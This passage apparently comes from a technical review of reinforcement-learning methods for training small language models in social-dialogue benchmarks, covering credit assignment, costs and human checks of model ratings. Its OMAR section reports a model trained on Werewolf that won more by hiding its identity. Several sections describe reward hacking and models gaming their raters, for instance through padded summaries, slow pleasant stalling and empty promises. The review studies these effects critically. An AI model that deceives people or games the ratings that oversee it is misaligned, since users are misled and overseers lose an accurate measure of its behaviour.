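The term in brackets is the value the utterance adds to a set of other utterances. The fraction weights each set so that the result is the utterance's average added value over every possible order of adding the utterances.

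For Nora's three utterances there are eight subsets. Suppose the simulations give these values:

| Utterances in the history | Value |
|---|---|
| None | 4 |
| Question | 5 |
| Insult | 1 |
| Offer | 6 |
| Question and insult | 2 |
| Question and offer | 9 |
| Insult and offer | 3 |
| All three | 6 |

With three utterances, the weight is 1/3 for adding an utterance to an empty set, 1/6 for adding it to each set of one, and 1/3 for adding it to the other two. The question's credit is

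$$\phi_{\text{question}} = \tfrac{1}{3}(5-4)+\tfrac{1}{6}(2-1)+\tfrac{1}{6}(9-6)+\tfrac{1}{3}(6-3) = 2$$

The same calculation gives

$$\phi_{\text{insult}} = \tfrac{1}{3}(1-4)+\tfrac{1}{6}(2-5)+\tfrac{1}{6}(3-6)+\tfrac{1}{3}(6-9) = -3$$

$$\phi_{\text{offer}} = \tfrac{1}{3}(6-4)+\tfrac{1}{6}(9-5)+\tfrac{1}{6}(3-1)+\tfrac{1}{3}(6-2) = 3$$

The credits add up to 2, which is the value of the whole conversation (6) minus the value of starting with nothing (4). The question adds 1 by itself but 3 when the offer is already there, because the two work well together. Its credit is therefore two-thirds of the offer's, compared with one-third under direct attribution. The insult gets a negative credit instead of 0.

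Feng and colleagues then rescale the credits in each conversation to run from 0 to 10, which gives the question 8.3, the insult 0 and the offer 10. This loses some of the information in the Shapley values, because the worst utterance in a conversation always gets 0, even if it helped. In their own worked example, a closing remark with a positive credit of 0.3 gets a reward of 0.

A conversation with $n$ utterances by one character has $2^n$ subsets, so simulating all of them soon takes too much computation as $n$ grows. Feng and colleagues sample at most 200 subsets and estimate the credits by weighted linear regression, a method called KernelSHAP. It gives the most weight to very small and very large subsets, where the effect of adding or removing one utterance is clearest.

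Simulated histories can also stop making sense. Without the question, Nora's offer refers to a move that Victor never mentioned. The rating model and the partner model may react to the gap instead of the offer.

### Results for SAVOIR

Feng and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B in the same general way as Yu and colleagues, with cloning, a reward model and GRPO. With GPT-4o as the partner, the trained model scored 7.18 on SOTOPIA-hard. They report a 7.5% improvement over *SOTOPIA-RL*, but that is relative to the 6.68 that *SOTOPIA-RL* scored in their rerun. Its published score was 7.17, almost the same as SAVOIR's. Feng and colleagues say both models had the same resources, which would make the rerun the fairer comparison, but the rerun may not have achieved the older method's best performance.

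Another comparison seems to contain an error. Feng and colleagues list a goal score of 7.80 and an overall score of 3.55 for *SOTOPIA-RL* in self-play on all tasks, but Yu and colleagues report exactly these scores for the cloned model. For *SOTOPIA-RL* with the cloned model as partner, Yu and colleagues report a goal score of 8.57. This is higher than SAVOIR's 8.43, but SAVOIR's partner was a copy of itself.

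Feng and colleagues also tested the two parts of their method separately on the hard tasks, with GPT-4o as the partner:

| Method | Goal score |
|---|---|
| *SOTOPIA-RL* (rerun) | 6.68 |
| Simulated value of each utterance alone | 6.89 |
| Shapley values without simulation | 6.96 |
| Both (SAVOIR) | 7.18 |

The third row is puzzling. According to the description, this version uses the final outcome of the full conversation as $v(S)$. Every non-empty subset would then have the same value, so every utterance would get the same credit. This is uniform attribution, which did badly in Yu and colleagues' experiment. Either the version that Feng and colleagues ran differed from the description, or the two experiments' results on uniform rewards conflict.

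Five expert annotators gave more direct support for SAVOIR's credit assignment. On the 14 hard scenarios, they found its credits fairer than those of *SOTOPIA-RL* 67.1% of the time and less fair 15.7% of the time. They also rated SAVOIR's replies as more strategic, at 4.06 against 3.41 on a five-point scale. Their agreement was moderate (kappa = 0.52).

### Rating progress before and after

The August 2026 paper *Enhancing Social Intelligence* takes a simpler route, which is to rate the goal before and after each utterance. If the score is $s$ before and $s'$ after, the reward is

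$$r = \frac{\hat g+1}{2}, \qquad \hat g = \begin{cases}\dfrac{s'-s}{10-s} & \text{if } s'\ge s\\[2mm] \dfrac{s'-s}{s} & \text{if } s'<s\end{cases}$$

An improvement counts as a fraction of the distance from the old score to 10, and a setback as a fraction of the distance from the old score to 0. If Nora's insult lowers her score from 4 to 2, then $\hat g = -0.5$ and the reward is 0.25. If her offer raises it from 2 to 4, then $\hat g = 0.25$ and the reward is about 0.63. If the score doesn't change, the reward is 0.5.

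The second rating comes before the partner answers, so the question is hard to rate. If the score is 2 both before and after Nora asks it, the reward is 0.5. Victor's news about the move might then raise the score to 4, but that change happens between Nora's utterances, so no reward includes it. To reward a good question, the rating model has to predict that it will lead to a useful answer.

The small model also writes a strategy of 20 to 50 words before each reply. Nora's strategy might be to find out why Victor is selling while keeping the tone friendly. The strategy gets its own rewards for its predicted outcome, its completeness and the goal progress of a reply based on it. In principle, these rewards can credit preparation that isn't reflected in the change in goal score.

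The strategy is also used when ratings are too close to trust. The small model writes eight replies to each context. If the variance of their goal scores is above 0.3, each reply is rewarded for progress toward the goal. Otherwise, the rating model scores how well each reply follows the strategy. This addresses GRPO's tendency to magnify small differences. The researchers measured the noise by making eight copies of a conversation with trivial changes, such as an extra space or different punctuation, and rating each copy. Across 50 conversations, the variance of the scores ranged from 0 to 0.6. A threshold of 0.3 therefore doesn't exclude all the noise, but it worked better than the higher thresholds they tried.

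With GPT-4o as the partner, Qwen2.5-7B had these goal scores:

| Training | All tasks | Hard tasks |
|---|---|---|
| None, but with strategies | 6.74 | 5.91 |
| Cloning | 8.27 | 7.11 |
| Cloning, then a goal reward for both strategy and reply | 8.56 | 7.23 |
| Cloning, then the full method | 8.78 | 7.65 |

Cloning accounts for most of the improvement. On the hard tasks, it added 1.20 points, and the full reinforcement learning added another 0.54. Reinforcement learning with only the goal reward added 0.12, so most of the benefit of reinforcement learning came from the additional rewards and the switch between them. In a separate comparison, the full method scored 7.63 on the hard tasks. Removing the strategy-following reward lowered the score to 7.50, and removing the goal reward lowered it to 7.21.

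Claude 3.5 Sonnet supplied the rewards, and GPT-4o rated the final conversations. The gain from reinforcement learning therefore can't come just from learning GPT-4o's preferences through its rewards, as it could in *SOTOPIA-RL*, although the two raters may share some preferences.

### What the methods cost and assume

The number of calls to a larger model varies widely. These estimates follow from the procedures in the papers and leave out the final evaluation:

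| Method | Rating and labeling calls | When they happen |
|---|---|---|
| SDPO | About 8 per failed conversation | Before preference training |
| *SOTOPIA-RL* | About 7 per conversation | Before training the reward model |
| SAVOIR | About 196 per character in a conversation with 8 utterances each | Before training the reward model |
| *Enhancing Social Intelligence* | About 25 per context | Throughout reinforcement learning |

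For SDPO, the eight calls are one to rate the original conversation, one to find the mistake, five to rate the replays and one to choose the segment. *SOTOPIA-RL* needs one call to rate the conversation and a separate labeling call for each of three dimensions for each of two characters. For a character with eight utterances, SAVOIR samples 98 subsets and simulates two endings for each, which it has to generate as well as rate. (The paper gives 98 for 16 utterances, but its formula gives 194.) The paper is inconsistent about whether its 7,500 training examples are utterances or conversations, which would mean roughly 184,000 or about 1.5 million simulations, respectively. It says this work is done only once and, together with training the reward model, takes 20 hours on two GPUs.

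The estimate for *Enhancing Social Intelligence* covers eight strategies, eight trial replies and eight replies to the chosen strategy. The method doesn't train a reward model to replace Claude, so calls to Claude continue throughout training. A reward model would make the ratings cheaper but add its own errors to Claude's.

The methods that are cheapest to run rely most on the rating model's judgment. SDPO uses the model to find a turn where the conversation could have gone better, but then tests that choice by replaying the conversation. *SOTOPIA-RL* relies on the model to judge which utterances caused the outcome after seeing only one version of the conversation. GPT-4o therefore cannot know whether Victor would have accepted $175 without hearing about the pickup.

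SAVOIR needs ratings only of complete conversations, the task on which SOTOPIA's raters were checked. But it depends on the simulated partner reacting realistically. If the model playing Victor ignores insults, they will look harmless in the simulations. *Enhancing Social Intelligence* doesn't need to simulate the rest of the conversation, but its rating model must judge unfinished conversations, and agreement with people on final goal scores is weak evidence that it does this accurately.

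All four methods also depend on the goal rating itself. If the rating model overrates Nora's $175 deal, SDPO may treat the conversation as a success and skip it, and *SOTOPIA-RL* will give the offer too much credit, even if GPT-4o has divided the rating accurately among the utterances.

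## Training on whole conversations as they unfold

In *SOTOPIA-RL*, the small model learns from its own new replies, but each conversation stops at the reply, and a reward model predicts how the rest would have gone. A more direct method lets the conversation continue. Nora asks her question, Victor answers, and they bargain until they agree or give up. Training then applies the final rating to all of Nora's turns, so the model can be rewarded for an early remark that helped bring about a much later result.

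A model that trains on its current conversations needs a steady supply of ratings because it produces new conversations after every update. In *SOTOPIA-π*, by contrast, GPT-4 rated the 1,000 conversations once. Repeated updates also give the small model many chances to exploit the rating model's weaknesses. If the rating model gives an extra point whenever a character sums up what both sides have gained, the small model writes more summaries, gets higher ratings, and writes still more in the next batch.

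### Passing a final reward back through the turns

PPO gets its expected reward from a second model, which it trains alongside the small one. This *value network* reads the conversation so far and predicts how much reward is still to come. If $V(s_t)$ is its prediction just before the model's utterance at turn $t$, and $r_t$ is the reward for that utterance, the surprise at that turn is

$$\delta_t = r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)$$

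The advantage adds in the surprises that come later, with less weight the further off they are:

$$A_t = \delta_t + \gamma\lambda A_{t+1}$$

Here $\gamma$ discounts later rewards and $\lambda$ sets how far later surprises count. After the last turn, both $V$ and $A$ are 0.

Take Nora's three utterances, with a final goal score of 6 as the only reward. Suppose the value network predicts 5 at the start, 7 once Victor has mentioned his move, and 4 after the insult. With $\gamma = 1$ and $\lambda = 0.95$, the advantages are:

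| Utterance | Prediction before it | Reward | Surprise | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question | 5 | 0 | 7 - 5 = 2 | 2 + 0.95 × (-1.1) = 0.96 |
| Insult | 7 | 0 | 4 - 7 = -3 | -3 + 0.95 × 2 = -1.1 |
| Offer | 4 | 6 | 6 - 4 = 2 | 2 |

Training makes the question and the offer more likely and the insult less likely, without a separate rating for any of them. The question also gets credit for Victor's answer, which the before-and-after ratings in *Enhancing Social Intelligence* did not include.

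The choice of $\lambda$ is a compromise. With $\lambda = 1$, each advantage is the final score minus the prediction, which gives 1, -1 and 2, so the insult lowers the advantage of the question that came before it. With $\lambda = 0$, the advantages are the surprises, and their accuracy depends entirely on the value network being right.

The value network's predictions are usually inaccurate at the start of training. The network learns by reducing the squared difference between its predictions and the rewards that followed. If it still predicts 5 everywhere, the three advantages are 0.90, 0.95 and 1, so every utterance gets nearly the same credit. PPO therefore needs many conversations before it can reliably give a good question more credit than an insult. It then uses the advantages to update the model with the same clipped objective as GRPO.

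### One model in every role

Jiang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *One Model, All Roles*, provided conversation partners by having Qwen2.5-7B play every character at once and learn from all of them, a method they call OMAR. Each conversation starts with up to two rounds from an existing transcript and continues for at most five turns per character. GPT-5 then scores each character on SOTOPIA's seven dimensions, and the combined score is that character's reward. To simplify the computation, all the characters speak at the same time and see one another's lines only on the next turn, so a buyer and a seller may name different prices at once.

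GRPO would not work here because it compares independent attempts at the same task. Nora and Victor are two sides of one deal, so the average of their rewards is not a sensible standard for either. Jiang and colleagues used PPO instead, but ordinary PPO treats a conversation as one long string of tokens. The final reward then has to pass back through hundreds of predictions, each with its own error, which makes the advantages unstable.

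OMAR therefore calculates advantages in two stages. The first treats each turn as a single step, as in Nora's table, and uses the value network's prediction at the turn's last token. The second treats the turn's advantage as a reward at the end of that turn and spreads it over the tokens in the same way. For Nora's insult, that reward would be -1.1, and the word "ridiculous" might get a more negative advantage than the word "bike".

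### OMAR's arena and its werewolves

Progress is hard to see when a model plays against itself. If a buyer and a seller both get better at bargaining, the price may stay the same, and so may any scores that depend on it. Jiang and colleagues conclude that SOTOPIA scores can't rise consistently in self-play even with perfect training, since one side's gain is the other's loss. That holds for the part of a score that depends on the price. But two copies of a model can both score higher by closing more deals or by settling near the middle, where the rating model gives each side partial credit. Self-play goal scores did rise in the *SDPO* experiments. However, a rising score may only mean that the two copies have learned to accommodate each other.

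To get around this, Jiang and colleagues set up an arena in which the trained model held 100 conversations with the untrained Qwen2.5-7B. The *SOTOPIA-RL* model talked with the same opponent in another set of conversations. They report moderate but consistent gains for OMAR over both on the dimensions they charted, which excluded secrets and financial benefits, where all the models scored close to zero. OMAR's lead was larger on five skills that the reward had not covered, such as persuasion, empathy and especially seeking compromises.

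The arena solves the problem of the changing opponent, but the choice of rater could still favor OMAR. GPT-5 supplied OMAR's rewards and a chat version of GPT-5 judged the arena, while *SOTOPIA-RL* had learned from GPT-4o's labels. OMAR may have led partly because it was trained on what a similar judge rates highly. One of the printed examples of "strategic commitment" shows how that could happen. A character who wants fried chicken offers to have it tonight and go to a salad bar tomorrow. The promise is a reasonable compromise, but the character gives up nothing by making it, because the conversation ends before tomorrow and nobody checks whether the promise is kept.

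In a second experiment, which depends less on a judge's opinion, Jiang and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on Werewolf, a game in which a few hidden werewolves try to avoid being voted out by the villagers. Players on the winning side got a reward of 1 and losers got 0, with a reduced reward for players who had left the game early. Using the trained model raised the werewolves' win rate from about 55% to 72%. Werewolves who survived to the end had hidden their identity in 59% of cases, compared with 35% for those voted out. This fits the idea that the model won by deceiving better, although surviving longer also gives a werewolf more chances to deceive.

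### What went wrong and what helped

Rewarding only the end of a conversation also rewards whatever nonsense came before a good ending. Werewolf makes this worse because one side always wins, however badly everyone plays. In OMAR's training, the small models often repeated other players' lines, copied out the game's instructions or mixed several languages in one utterance. Without countermeasures, training failed easily and produced little of use. Jiang and colleagues used three:

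- They began with supervised fine-tuning on good transcripts, including Werewolf games by human experts, so that the model already spoke sensibly and in the right format.
- GPT-5 checked each utterance for naturalness, some sign of reasoning, correct format, and common faults such as copied instructions. If an utterance failed, its turn-level reward became zero, even when the conversation ended well.
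- They stopped training when many utterances failed these checks, when reward hacking became severe, or when the model's choice of words kept getting more random.

The quality check makes the method more expensive, because a conversation in which two characters take five turns each needs up to ten checks as well as the final rating. It also weakens the claim that social skills emerged from final rewards alone, since GPT-5 screened every turn. Early stopping limits the damage but doesn't remove its cause, so a developer can't get a better model just by training for longer.

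### Rating every turn as well as the outcome

*SocialRL* builds a full reward from this kind of check. After each of the small model's utterances, Qwen3.5-35B applies its pass-or-fail criteria for six qualities: progress toward the goal, choice of tactic, handling of the other character's feelings, fit with the profile, coherence with the conversation so far, and quality as a single turn.

The same call to the rating model sets the weights. Coherence, character and rapport matter most early in a conversation, and the goal and tactics matter most in the middle. Near the end, the weights balance closing the deal with keeping the relationship. The rating model judges the stage from the content rather than the turn number, and no weight can exceed 0.5.

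Suppose Nora says the bicycle looks well cared for. With made-up weights that follow this pattern, the same compliment is worth more at the start than in the middle:

| Quality | Share passed | Early weight | Middle weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | 0 | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| Tactic | 0.5 | 0.10 | 0.25 |
| Feelings | 1 | 0.30 | 0.15 |
| Profile | 1 | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| Coherence | 1 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Turn quality | 1 | 0.10 | 0.15 |
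| Weighted score | | 0.85 | 0.58 |

Wang and colleagues multiply this score by 0.3 to get the reward for the turn, and add 1 to the last turn's reward if the model achieved its goal. They chose both values by testing several on validation data.

The small rewards add up over a conversation. Suppose every utterance has a weighted score of 0.7. With *SocialRL*'s discount of 0.95 per turn, a model that reaches its goal in five utterances receives a total of about 1.8, while one that takes ten receives about 2.3. The reward therefore favors a pleasant, slow conversation over a quick success, unless the rating model lowers its scores for needless stalling, as its instructions for turn quality require.

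### SocialRL's gains

Wang and colleagues trained four small models and tested each with four partners. These are the average results before and after training. The first two columns give the percentage of goals achieved, and the last two give goal scores from 0 to 10:

| Small model | New *SOTOPIA-π* tasks | AgentSense | SOTOPIA, all | SOTOPIA-hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 42.3 → 52.3 | 58.4 → 66.7 | 5.78 → 6.95 | 4.55 → 5.99 |
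| Qwen3-8B | 50.8 → 54.7 | 73.3 → 80.5 | 7.49 → 7.78 | 6.68 → 7.07 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 52.4 → 59.6 | 86.0 → 87.2 | 7.57 → 8.00 | 6.72 → 6.89 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 30.5 → 52.3 | 46.3 → 68.1 | 5.60 → 7.42 | 5.82 → 6.67 |

The average gain is 9.2 percentage points, counting a tenth of a point on the last two tests as one percentage point. Much of it comes from Gemma, which started as the weakest model. Without Gemma, the average is 6.4.

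The averages over partners also hide some losses. With GPT-5.5 as the partner on the hard tasks, Qwen3-8B fell from 6.58 to 5.94 and Gemma from 7.05 to 6.22. Wang and colleagues write that the remaining weaknesses include compromising too readily and responding rigidly to unexpected moves, and a strong partner could exploit both.

In an example from the paper, the judge seems to have scored who took the initiative as well as what happened. Ethan wants to speed up Benjamin's play in a board game without upsetting him. When the untrained model plays Ethan, Benjamin himself suggests a limit of one minute per turn, and Ethan gets a goal score of 0. When the trained model plays Ethan, he suggests a timer, Benjamin proposes ninety seconds, and Ethan accepts and gets a 1. The trained Ethan did more to solve the problem and got Benjamin to commit to the rule, but the untrained model's conversation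 produced the stricter limit.

### The case for PPO over GRPO

To find out which parts of the method mattered, Wang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B in several ways and tested it on the new *SOTOPIA-π* tasks with GPT-5.5:

| Training | Goals achieved |
|---|---|
| None | 52.5% |
| PPO with the final reward only | 53.2% |
| GRPO with all the rewards | 53.4% |
| PPO with all the rewards | 63.3% |

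Neither PPO nor the turn-by-turn rewards helped much alone. *SocialRL*'s final reward is a single yes or no, while OMAR's combines seven graded scores and comes with a quality check on each turn. This difference may explain why the final reward helped less in *SocialRL* than in OMAR.

Wang and colleagues also offer a mathematical argument against using GRPO for whole conversations. GRPO compares each conversation's final score with its group's average, while PPO compares it with the score the value network predicted from that point in the conversation. Suppose the group's average is 6. In one conversation, Victor is about to accept and the value network predicts an 8, but Nora fumbles and ends with a 7. GRPO gives her fumble a positive advantage because 7 is above average, while PPO gives it an advantage of -1. In another, Nora has already insulted Victor and the value network predicts a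 3, but she apologizes and ends with a 5. GRPO gives the apology a negative advantage, while PPO gives it +2.

Over many conversations these errors average out, so GRPO still pushes in roughly the right direction, but with more noise. Before GRPO's rescaling by the standard deviation, the extra variance is approximately

$$\Delta = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \mathbb{E}\Big[\|U_m\|^2\,\big(V(s_{m-1})-b_m\big)^2\Big]$$

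where $M$ is the number of turns, $V(s_{m-1})$ is the true expected reward before turn $m$, $b_m$ is GRPO's comparison value for that turn, and $U_m$ is the direction in which training would move the model's parameters to make the utterance more likely. The term in parentheses is large whenever the same turn number can mean near-agreement in one conversation and a quarrel in another.

The formula assumes a perfect value network. A real one adds a similar term for its own errors, and if those errors are larger than the mismatch in GRPO, the comparison reverses. The objection doesn't apply to GRPO as *SOTOPIA-RL* uses it, because all the replies in a group there start from the same point in the conversation. The experiment supports the argument, with a difference of 9.9 points, but Wang and colleagues describe repeated evaluations rather than repeated training runs, so a second training run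 might give a different margin.

### Deciding how much to think

A small model can also improve by reasoning before it speaks, at the price of more tokens. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Social Learning via Mode Policy Optimization for Language Agents*, trained small models to choose how deeply to reason on each turn. Their algorithm, AMPO, offers four depths:

1. Reply at once.
2. Consider the other character's intention and a suitable style, then draft a reply.
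3. Also review the history, the goal and the state of play, and choose a strategy.
4. Compare several strategies by imagining how each would turn out.

The small model first learns the four formats from examples written by the larger Qwen2.5-72B. It then writes 16 replies to the same context, each beginning with a marker for the chosen depth. The reward is the scaled change in goal score that *Enhancing Social Intelligence* also uses, multiplied by a factor that depends on the reply's length, excluding the reasoning. That factor is 1 for replies of up to 175 tokens, 0.5 at 250 and 0 at 325 or more.

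AMPO adds two advantages for each reply. The first compares the reply's reward with those of its group, as in GRPO. The second compares the average reward of the reply's depth with the averages of the other depths. If Nora uses only two depths, and her instant replies average 0.5 and her most deliberate ones 0.7, the second advantage is -1 for every instant reply and +1 for every deliberate one. If all 16 replies earn the same reward, AMPO instead favors the depth with the shortest outputs, which teaches the model not to deliberate when doing so doesn't raise the reward.

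Unlike OMAR and *SocialRL*, AMPO trains on single replies rather than whole conversations. It takes 2,057 contexts from conversations that the cloned model held earlier and samples 16 replies to each, without continuing the conversation after any of them. To cover the whole course of a conversation, Wang and colleagues sampled early turns, later turns where the goal hadn't yet been reached, and turns after success. Without this variety, the goal score on the hard tasks fell from 7.85 to 7.12.

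These are the self-play results for Qwen2.5-7B, with GPT-4o as the judge:

| Training | Goal, all tasks | Goal, hard tasks | Tokens per turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instant replies only | 8.55 | 7.08 | 101 |
| Deepest reasoning only | 8.86 | 7.62 | 972 |
| GRPO with all four depths | 8.87 | 7.44 | 905 |
| AMPO | 8.95 | 7.85 | 647 |
| AMPO without the length factor | 8.64 | 7.56 | 1,617 |

GRPO learned to use the deepest reasoning almost every time. AMPO used it in 53% of the first four turns and shifted toward instant replies later, when there was less left to decide. Compared with instant replies, AMPO scored 0.77 points higher on the hard tasks and 0.40 higher on all tasks, but used more than six times as many tokens. Whether the gain justifies the extra tokens depends on how many conversations the model will hold after training, because the added token use recurs on every turn.

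The reported 7.0% gain over GRPO, with 32.8% fewer tokens, is for Llama-3.1-8B. It refers to the overall score on the hard tasks, which rose from 3.44 to 3.68. That scale starts at -4.29, so the percentage means little. If the scale is shifted to start at 0, the gain is 3%. The goal score rose from 7.59 to 8.06. The claimed 15.6% lead over GPT-4o comes from pairing each model with itself. With GPT-4o as the partner for both, the lead is 10%.

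Some of the evidence for AMPO doesn't depend on a rater. In a buying and selling game from NegotiationArena, a set of bargaining games scored by profit, Qwen2.5-7B won 38.1% of games before training, 52.6% after GRPO and 54.6% after AMPO. Most of the improvement therefore came from training the model to reason at all, and little from teaching it when to stop.

### Feedback on every token

The methods so far all reduce a judgment to a number, which doesn't show which words the small model should change. *Towards Communication-Efficient Social Intelligence in Language Agents* instead uses Teacher-Assisted Communication Training (TACT), in which a larger teacher model, Qwen3.5-27B, responds directly to the words of the small model, Qwen3.5-4B. DeepSeek-v4-pro rates finished conversations only for evaluation, so the small model isn't trained to raise those ratings.

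The small model plays both characters but learns from only one character's turns. At each of those turns, the teacher writes one alternative that says the same thing in fewer words and another that may try a different move. The partner then replies once to the original and once to each alternative, and a simple formula picks the alternative that seems to help most per token. The conversation continues with the original utterance.

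The formula compares the probability the small model assigns to the text of its own goal before and after the exchange, so it needs no ratings. It assumes that progress makes the goal easier to predict. This measure is crude, because if Nora said she wanted to pay $160, the text of her goal would become easier to predict whether or not Victor agreed. Choosing the eligible alternative with the largest rise in this measure gave a goal score of 5.09 on all tasks, compared with 5.05 for choosing among them at random. The gap was wider on the hard tasks.

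The chosen alternative goes to the teacher as a reference. The teacher then reads the small model's *original* utterance and gives each token $y_i$ the feedback

$$A_i = \log q(y_i \mid \text{context, reference}) - \log p(y_i \mid \text{context})$$

where $q$ is the probability the teacher assigns to the token, given everything before it, and $p$ is the small model's own probability. If the small model gave "ridiculous" a probability of 0.2 in Nora's insult and the teacher gives it 0.01, the feedback is $\log(0.01/0.2)$, or -3.0. If a harmless word had 0.5 from the small model and 0.6 from the teacher, its feedback is 0.2. A single utterance supplies dozens of such signals, compared with one number for a whole conversation.

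If a cloned model opens a conversation clumsily, it may end up in a situation that its training data never covered. When training uses whole conversations as they unfold, the teacher comments on the small model's own replies in the situations it gets into.

These are the results with the untrained Qwen3.5-4B as the partner:

| Training | Goal, all tasks | Goal, hard tasks | Tokens per conversation, all tasks | Turns, all tasks |
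|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.33 | 3.46 | 300 | 13.1 |
| None, but with a prompt to be concise | 4.69 | 3.86 | 235 | 13.0 |
| Teacher feedback without a reference or selection | 4.96 | 3.69 | 275 | 11.1 |
| Cloning, then SDPO | 5.28 | 3.54 | 436 | 14.4 |
| TACT | 5.61 | 4.37 | 281 | 14.2 |

TACT had the highest goal scores and used 36% fewer tokens than SDPO. Compared with the untrained model, it used only 7% fewer tokens and took about one more turn. A one-sentence prompt reduced token use by 22% and also raised the goal score, so it is worth trying before training.

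TACT's advantage over simpler teacher feedback is uncertain. The reported version of TACT comes from partway through training, while most of the alternatives were tested in their final versions, and the amount of training varied, so the paper calls the comparisons among TACT's variants descriptive. On 500 AgentSense tasks, TACT raised the success rate from 48.4% to 54.2% and cut tokens by 12%. The simpler feedback reached 54.6%, with somewhat longer conversations than TACT's.

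### Spending a fixed budget

The scores of these four methods can't settle which one to buy, because the partners and judges differ. The costs are easier to compare. These are rough estimates from the published settings:

| Method | Feedback needed in training | Cost in use |
|---|---|---|
| OMAR | Up to 11 GPT-5 calls per conversation, or 35,000 for its 3,200 training conversations | Ordinary replies |
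| *SocialRL* | 500,000 to 1 million turn ratings and 106,000 outcome ratings | Ordinary replies |
| AMPO | About 33,000 ratings for each pass over its contexts | About 600 tokens per turn |
| TACT | Two alternatives, up to three partner replies and one teacher reading per utterance, but no ratings | Ordinary replies |

For developers with a small budget, training on single replies is the safer start. It needs no partner during reinforcement learning and no value network, and developers can choose contexts from every stage of a conversation. Those who can't afford to run AMPO's reasoning once the model is deployed can use the same method to train a model that replies instantly, without reasoning, and lose less than half a point on SOTOPIA's ordinary tasks.

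Token-level feedback suits a developer who has a capable larger model but no rating model that agrees well with people. The developer needs access to the probability that the larger model, the teacher, gives each token, and the teacher must use the same tokenizer as the small model. In practice, the teacher is therefore an open model, usually from the same family. As with behavior cloning, the small model will also pick up the teacher's habits.

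Training on whole conversations makes most sense when early moves matter and the result is easy to verify, as in a sale. *SocialRL*'s results suggest that a developer who chooses it should also have each turn rated, since the final reward alone raised the success rate by less than a point. OMAR is the natural choice for groups because one model plays every role, but it needs its quality checks, and each extra participant enlarges the training batch, which limits the size of the group.

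Some of the money should go to a second rating model that takes no part in training, because the longer a small model trains against one rater, the less useful that rater's scores are for measuring what the model has learned. AMPO used Qwen2.5-72B's ratings for training and GPT-4o's for testing, whereas in *SocialRL* DeepSeek-v4-flash apparently supplied both the final reward and the test scores.

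## Comparing the rated gain with people's ratings

In two experiments, *SOTOPIA-π* and *SOTOPIA-RL*, people scored conversations by small models that had gone through different amounts of training. In both, people could confirm about half of the gain in the larger model's ratings, but the samples are too small to estimate the share precisely.

### How people scored the conversations

For *SOTOPIA-π*, Wang, Yu and colleagues had GPT-4 and human annotators score the same 28 conversations per model on all seven SOTOPIA dimensions. Each model had two conversations for each of the 14 hard scenarios, always with GPT-3.5-turbo as its partner.

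Thirty of the annotators came from Prolific, a site that recruits people for research, and four were internal. To qualify, a Prolific worker had to score a sample conversation within two points of the internal annotators' average. Few did, so the researchers also admitted people whose scores fell outside that range but whose written reasons made sense, and told them which instructions to reread.

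Two annotators scored each conversation without knowing which character the tested model had played. The researchers discarded ratings when the two disagreed strongly (by more than five points on the goal, for example), or when the written reasons were empty or contradicted the score. They sent the conversation to new annotators and repeated this until every conversation had acceptable ratings. Strong disagreement alone removed about 20% of the data. Such disagreement was more common for poor conversations, such as those where a character suddenly left, so the filter probably affected the weaker models' scores most.

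After filtering, pairs of annotators agreed on the goal score 80% of the time, with a kappa of 0.60. These figures imply a chance agreement of 50%, which suggests that the researchers sorted the 11 possible scores into two bands before measuring agreement. Two annotators may therefore have counted as agreeing whenever their scores fell in the same band. The human averages are a better standard than one person's opinion, but still rough.

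### The gain by each rater

These are the average goal scores for the 28 conversations:

| Model | GPT-4's rating | People's rating | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B before training | 3.25 | 2.89 | 0.36 |
| Self-reinforcement only | 3.96 | 3.32 | 0.64 |
| Behavior cloning only | 4.82 | 3.55 | 1.27 |
| Cloning, then self-reinforcement | 5.71 | 4.29 | 1.42 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 4.21 | 4.08 | 0.13 |
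| GPT-4 | 5.89 | 5.25 | 0.64 |

The share of the full method's gain that people confirmed is

$$\frac{4.29-2.89}{5.71-3.25}=\frac{1.40}{2.46}\approx 57\%$$

The other 1.06 points of the gain appear only in GPT-4's ratings. They matter most when comparing the trained model with GPT-4 as a player. Training closed 93% of the gap between Mistral-7B and GPT-4 according to GPT-4's ratings, but 59% according to people's ratings.

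The choice of rater also changes one ranking. Wang, Yu and colleagues write that the small model surpasses GPT-3.5 after a single round of cloning. GPT-4's ratings support this (4.82 against 4.21), but people rated the cloned model about half a point lower than GPT-3.5-turbo.

Splitting the gain by training step gives very different shares:

| Training step | Gain by GPT-4 | Gain by people | Share confirmed |
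|---|---|---|---|
| Cloning the untrained model | 1.57 | 0.66 | 42% |
| Self-reinforcement after cloning | 0.89 | 0.74 | 83% |
| Self-reinforcement without cloning | 0.71 | 0.43 | 61% |

Of the 1.06 excess points, 0.91 appeared when the small model learned to copy GPT-4 (cloning) and the other 0.15 when it trained on its own highly rated conversations (self-reinforcement).

The 83% is weaker evidence for self-reinforcement than it seems, because both raters read the same 28 conversations. If the final model happened to do unusually well in those, both would score it highly. On the 140 hard conversations that only GPT-4 rated, self-reinforcement added just 0.09 points, so people's ratings may be accurate for a sample in which the model did unusually well by chance.

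The full method's gain also shrinks on the larger sample, from 2.46 points to 1.50. The closeness of that 1.50 to people's 1.40 doesn't show that the raters agree, because people never scored the other conversations. If people had confirmed the same 57% of the gain on the larger sample, their gain would have been about 0.85.

### How much 28 conversations can show

Wang, Yu and colleagues ran paired t-tests on the human scores, pairing conversations from the same scenario. The p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the two models were equally good, and values below 0.05 conventionally count as significant. The intervals in the last column are rough estimates calculated from the published differences and t-values, assuming 14 pairs.

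| Full method compared with | Difference in goal score, by people | p-value | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B before training | 1.40 | 0.059 | -0.1 to 2.9 |
| Self-reinforcement only | 0.97 | 0.21 | -0.6 to 2.6 |
| Cloning only | 0.74 | 0.49 | -1.5 to 3.0 |
| GPT-4 | -0.96 | 0.21 | -2.5 to 0.6 |

None of these differences is significant, although the comparison with the untrained model comes close. Even if the gain of 2.46 in GPT-4's ratings were exact, the first interval is so wide that the gain in people's ratings could be anywhere from zero to that full amount. The human scores also can't establish that the trained model is worse than GPT-4.

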